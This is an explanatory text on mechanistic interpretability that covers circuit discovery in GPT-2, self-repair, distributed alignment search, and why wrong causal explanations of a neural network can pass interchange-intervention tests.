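To assemble a circuit, researchers start with the output as the receiver and look for heads that affect it directly. These heads become the next receivers, and the search continues backwards. Path effects show which components are connected, but to determine what each one does, researchers also need to examine what it reads and writes, and then test the circuit as a whole.

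### Gender bias in GPT-2

The 2020 study by Vig and colleagues was an early application of mediation analysis to language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The researchers defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

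Vig and colleagues then kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave some neurons the activations they have for "man". In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching neurons one at a time added up to 4.0 on average, while patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that the neurons act synergistically.

Some of that gap may come from the choice of scale. If each of seven neurons independently doubles the ratio, their separate effects are 1 each and add up to 7, but together they multiply the ratio by 128, an effect of 127. On a logarithmic scale, the seven effects would add up to the joint effect. For this reason, among others, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference. A logit is the score from which a model computes a token's probability, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Probabilities are less suitable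 for comparing components, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Attention heads behaved differently in a second experiment, which used sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Across the versions of GPT-2, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3 per cent. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them. The other 134 may still have had individual effects, because many heads reduced the effect and could cancel the contributions of others.

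### A circuit for finding the right name

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, a simple task in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small assigned a higher logit to the correct name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56. For the changed prompts, the researchers used three unrelated names so that no name was repeated.

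Working backwards from the output with path patching, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its main parts perform three steps:

- Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
- Four "S-inhibition" heads use this information to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
- Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, the "negative name movers", lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers suggest this hedges the model's predictions.

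The S-inhibition heads transmit two signals, the position of the repeated name and its identity. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each by patching in activations from sentences with one or both signals altered. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, where each signal is 1 if intact and −1 if it points to the other name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The two effects are nearly additive here, so it makes sense to say that position contributes more than identity.

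To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all attention heads outside it with their averages over the prompts with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, mentioning Mary twice as well should mislead it. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

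The circuit is still a common test case, and Asiaee used it in 2026 to evaluate statistical methods. But it has become less useful for testing whether AI agents can discover circuits, because an agent could report the right answer from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 described the main classes of heads when simply asked about the circuit.

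### Self-repair

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the output. Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now contributed more. They labelled eight of them "backup name movers". The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to increase it.

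Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on factual prompts, such as ones about which sport a player is known for. The direct effect was what the layer itself added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect was how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

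For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also deprives later layers of information, which might be expected to add to the effect. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token,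 and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Possibly 30 per cent of this self-repair comes from normalisation, a step that divides the model's final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so the division scales up the contributions that remain. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2 per cent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 although no other component has changed its output, so self-repair on this scale doesn't require a backup mechanism.

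### What a null result leaves open

If replacing a component's activation doesn't change the output, the component may still matter. Another component may already be producing the same result, as when both inputs to an OR gate are on. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A backup component may also become active only after the replacement. Or the component may feed two later parts whose effects cancel, or have nearly the same activation on the original prompt as on the one that supplied the replacement.

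Researchers can often distinguish these cases. They can freeze all later components to measure a direct effect that self-repair would otherwise hide, as path patching did to find the name movers. They can also remove a component and measure the direct effects again to identify its backups. Even without these steps, removing a self-repaired component usually has a visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues' figure of about 70 per cent compensation, which leaves about 30 per cent of the original effect.

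Corrupting components together as well as separately shows how their effects interact. In the OR network, corrupting A or B alone causes no loss, but corrupting both causes a loss of 1, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate losses. In the AND network, corrupting either one or both causes a loss of 1, so the joint loss is 1 less than the sum. The difference is zero if the components' effects simply add. A positive difference points to redundancy, while a negative one suggests that the components depend on each other.

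The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 possible sets, so researchers have to sample sets or search for informative ones.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the remaining performance. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should stay close whichever heads are missing. They stayed close when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search that built up the set of removed heads one at a time, to make the gap as large as possible, found sets for which the logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, 87 per cent of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

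## How are variables found when they are spread over many neurons?

The swaps described so far replaced whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which works only if each variable has components that represent nothing else. Often, variables share components. A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it helps represent several concepts, an idea Geiger and colleagues trace to work from the 1980s. Variables can share neurons because a later neuron can read a variable from a weighted combination of many neurons as easily as from one. Swapping a single shared neuron changes parts of several variables at once, so the test can fail even if the hypothesis is right.

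### Two bits in a tilted coordinate system

The 2025 theory of Geiger and colleagues includes a network small enough to check by hand. It has two input bits, X1 and X2, and two neurons:

- Y1 = 0.94 X1 + 0.34 X2
- Y2 = −0.34 X1 + 0.94 X2

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the neurons hold the two bits in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. The output function undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered bits and returns 1 if the sum is 2, so the network computes X1 AND X2.

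Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores each bit separately and then combines them, and that Y1 holds the first bit. With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 1), setting the first bit to 1 should make the output 1. But swapping in Y1's value from the source input sets Y1 to 1.28 and leaves Y2 at 0.94, from which the output function recovers 0.88 and 1.32 instead of two bits. Their sum is 2.20, so the output is 0. Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, swapping Y1 gives the predicted output 13 times, compared with 12 for a neuron that has no effect.

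Now describe the same two neurons with new coordinates:

- R1 = 0.94 Y1 − 0.34 Y2
- R2 = 0.34 Y1 + 0.94 Y2

R1 always equals X1 and R2 always equals X2. To swap R1, we compute both coordinates on both inputs, replace the base's R1 with the source's, and convert the result back into values for Y1 and Y2. For the pair above, the neurons become (1.28, 0.60) and the network outputs 1, as predicted. All 16 swaps now succeed, without any change to the network.

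R1 is a direction in the space of activations, and several such directions together span a subspace. We can treat either as a variable because the change of coordinates is invertible and so loses no information. Interventions on the new coordinates also behave like interventions on ordinary variables. Geiger and colleagues require that the order not matter when we set two different variables, and that only the second setting count when we set the same variable twice. The digits of a whole number also qualify, since we can change the tens digit of 5,327 without changing the others. A single neuron could in principle store several variables in this way, but no rotation would separate them.

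### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance, and a layer may have thousands of dimensions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the coordinates by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains networks. For one high-level variable, it works as follows:

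1. Choose a layer with d activations, and decide how many dimensions, k, the variable gets.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. This is an invertible map that turns the activation vector h into new coordinates Rh without changing any lengths or angles.
3. Pick a base and a source input, and work out the high-level model's prediction for the swap, as in any interchange intervention. This prediction is the counterfactual label.
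4. Run the network on the base, but replace h with h\* = R⁻¹[(1 − m) × Rh(base) + m × Rh(source)]. Here m is a list of d numbers, which are 1 for the variable's k coordinates and 0 for the others, and × multiplies coordinate by coordinate.
5. Compute the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network now gives to the counterfactual label. Adjust R to reduce it, leaving the network's weights and the high-level model alone.
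6. Repeat for many pairs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

The loss is 0.11 if the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The search uses this loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it. When a hypothesis has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source input.

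The researcher has to choose k before running the search, and trying every value for a layer with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the boundary of the subspace together with R. The entries of m can now lie between 0 and 1, and a temperature controls how sharply they fall at the boundary. With a boundary at 10 and a temperature of 1, the entry for coordinate 9 is 0.73 and the entry for coordinate 11 is 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, they are almost exactly 1 and 0. The method lowers the temperature during training and rounds the entries to 0 or 1 for the final test. Researchers still use learned masks of this kind, for example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

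### Hierarchical equality

The first test of DAS used the same task as the earlier hand-built network. The task is to answer yes if both pairs of objects match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, with a random vector representing each object. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy, including on objects that were not in the training data.

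The main hypothesis was that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. A rival hypothesis had a single variable for the identity of the first object and left all the comparing to the last step. Both algorithms solve the task perfectly. The researchers generated 640,000 training examples for each alignment and reported the best of three runs. This table shows interchange intervention accuracy in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

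| Dimensions per variable | Both equality relations | Identity of first object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 51% |
| 2 | 97% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 52% |

Searching through groups of neighbouring neurons gave at most 60 per cent for the main hypothesis. Converting the learned rotation into the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 73 per cent. An experimenter who only swapped neurons would therefore have rejected a hypothesis that fits the network perfectly in other coordinates. In the second layer, DAS scored at most 57 per cent, so the two results can be separated only early in this network.

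These accuracies come from the same data that the search used for fitting. This is normally a serious weakness, but it matters little here because splitting 16 dimensions into two halves takes only 64 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise 640,000 examples.

The researchers also ran the search on a BERT model trained on the task from their 2020 study, in which two sentences differ by one word. They found subspaces for "the sentences contain a negation" and "the first word implies the second" that passed 100 per cent of swaps, with 256 dimensions for each variable. They then searched inside the second subspace for the identity of one of the two words, and found it with up to 98 per cent accuracy. They interpreted this to mean that the subspace stores the identities of the two words rather than the relation itself, which later layers could work out from them. The same check on the equality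 network found no trace of the first object inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" (50 to 51 per cent accuracy).

### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Four algorithms would all solve the task:

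| Algorithm | Variable to find | Accuracy with a random rotation | Best accuracy after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | about 50% | 90% |
| Both boundaries | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | about 50% | 86% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | about 60% | 70% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as one interval | about 60% | 72% |

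Suppose the base prompt asks whether $2 is between $3 and $8, so the answer is no. The source prompt has a price above its own lower limit. If Alpaca checks the lower limit separately, replacing the result of that check with the result from the source prompt should change its answer to yes, because $2 is below $8.

The boundary checks rose 36 to 40 points above their baselines, while the other two variables rose only 10 to 12. Layer 10, shortly after the price in the text, was a good place to find the boundary variables, and the results suggest that Alpaca then copies them to the last token before it answers. In successful runs, each variable needed 5 to 10 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 200 to 400 dimensions for a single yes-or-no value.

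On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the hypothesis with both boundaries still predicted the output of up to 71 per cent of swaps. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

### Are neurons or autoencoder features good enough?

DAS requires a starting hypothesis, but other methods can propose candidate variables without one. The most prominent is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to one concept.

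*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on a common benchmark, with test sets hidden from the people submitting methods. For neurons, autoencoder features and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), the researchers used the high-level model to learn which ones to swap. For DAS, they used it to learn the directions themselves. They also tested swapping the whole vector.

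One hypothesis was that the model answers multiple-choice questions by first finding the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter there. Suppose the right answer is the fourth of A, B, C and D in the base question, and the second of P, Q, R and S in the source question. The model should answer B if the swapped part carries the position, or Q if it carries the letter.

The table gives the percentage interchange intervention accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B. The first number is the average over layers and the second is the accuracy at the best layer.

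| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, questions about colours | 77, 91 | 66, 73 | 53, 74 | 58, 65 | 46, 68 |
| Answer position, school science questions | 74, 84 | 69, 82 | 72, 83 | 55, 67 | 47, 72 |
| Continent of a named city | 75, 83 | 68, 80 | 62, 74 | 64, 72 | 53, 62 |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 54, 65 | 47, 58 | 37, 56 | 38, 55 | 35, 45 |

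DAS scores highest in every row, though on the science questions its best layer is only 1 or 2 points ahead of neurons and principal components. It has an advantage because it is the only method allowed to build directions to suit the hypothesis, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as a target for the other methods. Autoencoder features and neurons can be compared more fairly because both went through the same selection, and the autoencoder features scored lower in all four rows. This is evidence against using these particular dictionaries to find variables that a researcher already has in mind. The benchmark doesn't test whether autoencoders help find variables that nobody had thought of.

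Swaps of the carried 1 mostly failed. In the benchmark's example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, so a successful swap should change the answer from 42 to 32. Results were at chance in Gemma 2 2B and only slightly better in Llama. The models may not use such a variable, or they may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. An open competition built on the benchmark gave some reason to consider the second possibility. The only team to enter the part on causal variables made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear maps, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

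Using the direction a probe learned would take less compute, but the directions that best detect a concept may be the wrong ones to intervene on. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that detection directions and steering directions are nearly perpendicular.

### The cost of searching

Gradient descent makes the search practical. In the equality experiment, one DAS run took 502 seconds on a single graphics card. Testing 32 groups of neurons took 31 seconds, but Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every possible group would have taken about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. For BERT, they estimated 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds.

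However, each DAS run covers only one location, so researchers have to repeat it for every layer and text position they want to consider, usually from several random starting points. *PLOT* (2026) describes DAS as powerful once someone has proposed a location, and first narrows down the candidates with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. HyperDAS, a 2025 variant, trains another network to propose the location.

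Searching many places also inflates the result, because the best of many scores is partly luck. To avoid this, researchers can choose the location using one set of pairs and report the accuracy on another. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this in a new search for the carried 1, this time in models that write out their working. It uses 1,024 pairs for fitting, 256 for choosing among the candidates and 64 for the final test. The chosen subspaces fill about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so they hardly narrow down where the variable is. Fitting a subspace of that size means adjusting about 4 million numbers with only 1,024 pairs, which makes the separate test essential. But the test has only 64 pairs, so each one changes the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

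### Finding a variable or creating one

DAS adjusts the alignment to make the hypothesis succeed as often as possible. A high score therefore shows that intervening on some subspace makes the network behave as predicted, but the network may never have used that subspace as a variable. Testing on held-out pairs rules out memorisation but not a subspace that pushes the output towards one answer or the other, since that would work on new pairs too.

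DAS can score above chance even on untrained networks. Geiger and colleagues ran it on random networks that had learned nothing about equality. Accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, presumably because a very wide random layer contains some combination of neurons that happens to change the output in the right way.

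Wu and colleagues did the same with a randomly initialised LLaMA of Alpaca's size and reached up to 69 per cent, when always giving the most common answer would have scored 66 per cent. The search had found a way to shift probability towards "yes" or "no", and could just as well shift it towards "dog" or "give". When they changed the prompts, the score fell to 0 per cent.

Alpaca's alignments still worked after such changes. The researchers fitted the left-boundary variable on prompts with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, and it scored 95 per cent on prompts with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The alignment for both boundaries scored 83 per cent both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they replaced yes and no with True and False. A subspace that only pushed the model towards the word "yes" should have failed the last test. This is the best evidence in the study that the search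 found something Alpaca already used.

Testing rival algorithms provides another check, because a search that could make any hypothesis succeed would give them high scores too. The first object's identity in the equality network and the midpoint in Alpaca did not score highly. However, *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how language models handle negation, warns that a subspace that passes one kind of swap might carry the source's answer or some other correlated feature instead of the proposed variable. Its test set therefore includes both swaps that should reverse the model's answer and swaps that should leave it unchanged. The study also compares disrupting the learned subspace with disrupting a random one of the same size.

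*Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that a subspace can pass many of these checks and still act through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. The controls also depend on keeping the map simple. In all the experiments with untrained networks described here, the search could only rotate the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

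## Can a wrong hypothesis pass every test?

A wrong hypothesis can pass every interchange intervention in a test, and more interventions of the same kind will not always expose it. The test inputs may not distinguish it from the right hypothesis. The network may fit several explanations equally well. The alignment may also be so flexible that it produces the predicted answers whatever the network does. Each problem needs a different remedy.

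### Two inputs that are always equal

Take a network with two input bits, in which each hidden neuron copies one bit and the output copies the first neuron:

H1 = X1, H2 = X2, Y = H1.

Of the two input bits, X1 and X2, only X1 affects the output. Suppose the two bits are equal in all the data, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher proposes a chain, A → B → C, in which B copies A and C copies B. The researcher aligns A with X2, B with H1 and C with Y, so the hypothesis wrongly traces the output back to X2.

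| Input | Intervention | Network's X2, H1, Y | Predicted A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | do(H1 = 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | do(H1 = 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows match, so the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network on the inputs in the data. It fails only in the last row, where the input is not in the data.

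The hypothesis agrees with the network on both permitted inputs, but it explains them wrongly, because X1 sets the output even there. This problem is separate from the lack of a guarantee about other inputs, which is true of every causal model. For any hypothesis that passes on a finite set of inputs, someone could build a second network that behaves identically on that set and differently on one further input. Researchers look inside a network to learn how it computes, partly so that they can predict its output on inputs they haven't tried, and here the wrong mechanism leads to a wrong prediction on the first new input.

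A milder suggestion is to limit the hypothesis to cases where X1 = X2. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, so explanations that hold only under certain conditions are still useful. All the hypothesis's predictions are then correct, but it remains a poor account of the mechanism because it still has the output depend on X2.

The wrong hypothesis passes every test only because no test changes one input without the other. If we set X2 to 1 and leave X1 at 0, the hypothesis predicts an output of 1, but the output stays at 0. Anyone with the network can run this experiment, but in practice it is hard to notice that two properties of the inputs always occur together.

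Trained networks can have the same problem. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the ink colour varied with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. On pictures with one digit edited, their answers differed from shape-based answers in 26 per cent of cases, the same rate as for colour-based answers. More pictures from the same source would not have revealed this, because colour and digit go together in those too.

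### Many explanations of one small network

Varying the inputs can still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a given behaviour can meet the usual criteria, a property called identifiability. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two input bits.

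They searched in the two directions that researchers commonly take:

- Circuit first: they ran every possible subset of the neurons and connections as a network of its own and kept the subsets with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations.
- Algorithm first: they took a formula for XOR, tried to match its intermediate gates to groups of neurons, and kept the alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

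The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second search covered two formulas from a list of 56. Both passed, with 159 alignments in total.

Different labels can fit the same activations. Suppose two neurons both hold the sum X1 + X2, and the output is 1 if the first neuron is at least 1 and the second is below 2. The first neuron then acts as OR and the second as AND. Since both neurons hold the same number on every ordinary run, the reverse labels fit equally well. An interchange intervention refutes the reverse labels. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 0), replacing the first neuron's value with its value from the source run makes the network output 1. Under the reverse labels, that neuron stands for AND, which is 0 on both inputs, so the predicted output is 0. Many of the 45,543 explanations might fail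 such a test, because their labels only had to fit the activations on the XOR data.

The 159 alignments did pass swaps. A similar network, worked out by hand, shows how two different algorithms can both succeed:

- First layer: A1 = X1 AND NOT X2, A2 = X2 AND NOT X1, A3 = X1 AND X2
- Second layer: B1 = A1 + A2 + A3, B2 = A3
- Output: 1 if B1 − B2 is at least 1, otherwise 0

One algorithm for XOR checks "only the first bit is on" and "only the second bit is on", and outputs 1 if either is true. It passes every swap of A1 and A2, because B1 − B2 always equals A1 + A2. Another algorithm checks "at least one bit is on" and "both bits are on", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. It passes every swap of B1 and B2, because they hold those two values.

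Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two algorithms above are incompatible by this definition, even though each correctly describes one layer. Some of the 159 alignments may conflict only in this harmless sense. But a researcher who tested just one of the algorithms would see a perfect score and might mistake that algorithm for the whole mechanism.

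When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first counts are too low because that search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

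Exhaustively searching a large network is impossible, but the researchers could do it for the last few layers of one that they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had fewer spare neurons. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a related result for pairs of networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with as few units as possible. If the two networks' activations match up to a linear map and a constant in two adjacent layers, their individual units also match, apart from order and scale. This gives some reason to expect fewer rival solutions to hard tasks. But the theorem compares two networks rather than two explanations of the same network, and trained language models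 are unlikely to use as few units as possible.

### Why any algorithm can fit any network

In the searches on XOR networks, each variable corresponded to a group of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotated coordinates. The 2025 theorem of Sutter and colleagues concerns what happens if the new coordinates can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. For any algorithm and any network, there is then an alignment under which every interchange intervention gives the predicted output, provided that five assumptions hold:

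- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
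- The network gives the correct answer on ordinary inputs.

These are weak assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the architecture of most language models) with random weights meets the second one with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, and no two gave the same activations. The third can fail in language models because some tokens may never be able to get the highest score, but this seems rare.

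We can illustrate the proof with four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and a layer of two neurons. We choose new coordinates P and Q so that input 1 gives the state (1, 1), input 2 gives (2, 2), and so on. P alone then identifies the input, so it can represent any variable the algorithm might use.

Next, suppose we swap P from a run on input 4 into a run on input 2. The result is (4, 2), a state that no ordinary run produces. The alignment has to translate (4, 2) back into activations before the network can continue, and so far nothing determines what they should be. We can therefore work out what the algorithm would answer after this swap and pick any unused activations for which the network gives that answer. We can treat all twelve mixed states of this kind in the same way. To fit a different algorithm, we only need to choose different activations for them.

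The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer for an infinite list of inputs. There are always enough unused activations, because activations are real numbers and there are too many of those to list. The network only has to give the right answers on ordinary runs and be able to produce each possible answer from some setting of its activations. The alignment contains the rest of the algorithm, in effect as a lookup table.

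### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such an alignment exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent would find one by training a small invertible network in place of the rotation in distributed alignment search.

The first experiment used the equality task from the original test of distributed alignment search. With rotations, the hypothesis that the network checks each pair of objects separately scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With the more flexible maps, it scored close to 100 per cent in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the network held the results of those checks. The hypothesis scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network.

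The flexible maps did not make every hypothesis succeed. The rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50 per cent. In the follow-up, the map reached over 99 per cent on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but never got above 55 per cent with 1.28 million. The map was probably too small for the lookup table that the proof requires, so we can infer little about the network from its failure.

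The other main task was indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. The hypothesis had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps scored 100 per cent on all four models while the weights were still random. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task.

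Training affected how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored close to 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 per cent only later, and a rotation came close only once the model was fully trained. In general, the rotation's accuracy followed the model's accuracy on the task much more closely than the flexible maps' accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues write that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the preference.

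### Are linear maps safe?

The proof fails if only rotations are allowed, because a rotation's effect on a few states determines its effect on all the others. We therefore can't choose where it sends each mixed state.

Trying only rotations is reasonable if networks store variables along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but they also cited small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way. Rotations alone would miss such a variable.

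A false hypothesis can also pass when the maps are linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The model is then given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The false hypothesis is that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is "is" or "are".

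For example, let G be the added neuron, whose value is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. Let N be a direction that controls the verb, with value −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model writes "are" whenever N is above 0. We can also describe these two quantities by their sum, S = G + N, and their difference, D = G − N. Apart from scale, this turns the axes by 45 degrees.

- "The man" gives G = −3 and N = −1, so S = −4 and D = −2.
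- "The woman" gives G = 3 and N = −1, so S = 2 and D = 4.

If we swap S from "the woman" into the run on "the man", we get S = 2 and D = −2. These values convert back to G = 0 and N = 2, so the model writes "are". A difference in gender has made the verb plural, through two directions that the model itself never connects.

An ordinary run refutes the hypothesis in this example, because the model writes "is" after "the woman". A false hypothesis that fits ordinary runs would be harder to detect. The 2026 study found such parasite features in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. So when the map is restricted, the theorem no longer applies, but a successful alignment may still not describe the network's own mechanism.

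### Charging for complexity and demanding generalisation

Researchers could penalise complex maps instead of forbidding them. The map in the proof needs an entry for every mixture of inputs, so almost any penalty would exclude it. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, where a complex classifier may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Proposals included measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and how much information is needed to describe it, but none settled the argument.

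Comparing a trained network with the same network at random weights avoids part of this problem. If the trained network needs a much simpler map, training has probably put something into the activations that the simple map can use. This comparison can still mislead. The two smallest Pythia models were harder to align after full training than before it, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

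Another option is to require the map to work on new inputs. The proof gives no reason to expect this, since it builds the map from complete knowledge of every input. In the experiments, however, the maps for untrained models worked on new sentences that combined familiar names in new ways. When the researchers tested the maps on names not used for fitting, the alignment failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100 per cent and the rotation did fairly well.

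Requiring generalisation to new inputs is the reply to the theorem with the most direct experimental support, but the result depends on how the test inputs are new. This requirement also offers little protection against parasite features. If one direction still separates men from women in new sentences, and another still controls the verb, a swap that combines the two will work just as well on those sentences.

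### Explanations that count as the same

Perhaps we shouldn't require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If several explanations of a network all let us predict and control it, we could accept them as a class. This doesn't answer the theorem by itself, because with unrestricted maps the class contains every algorithm. It becomes useful once the maps are limited and the remaining explanations are interchangeable.

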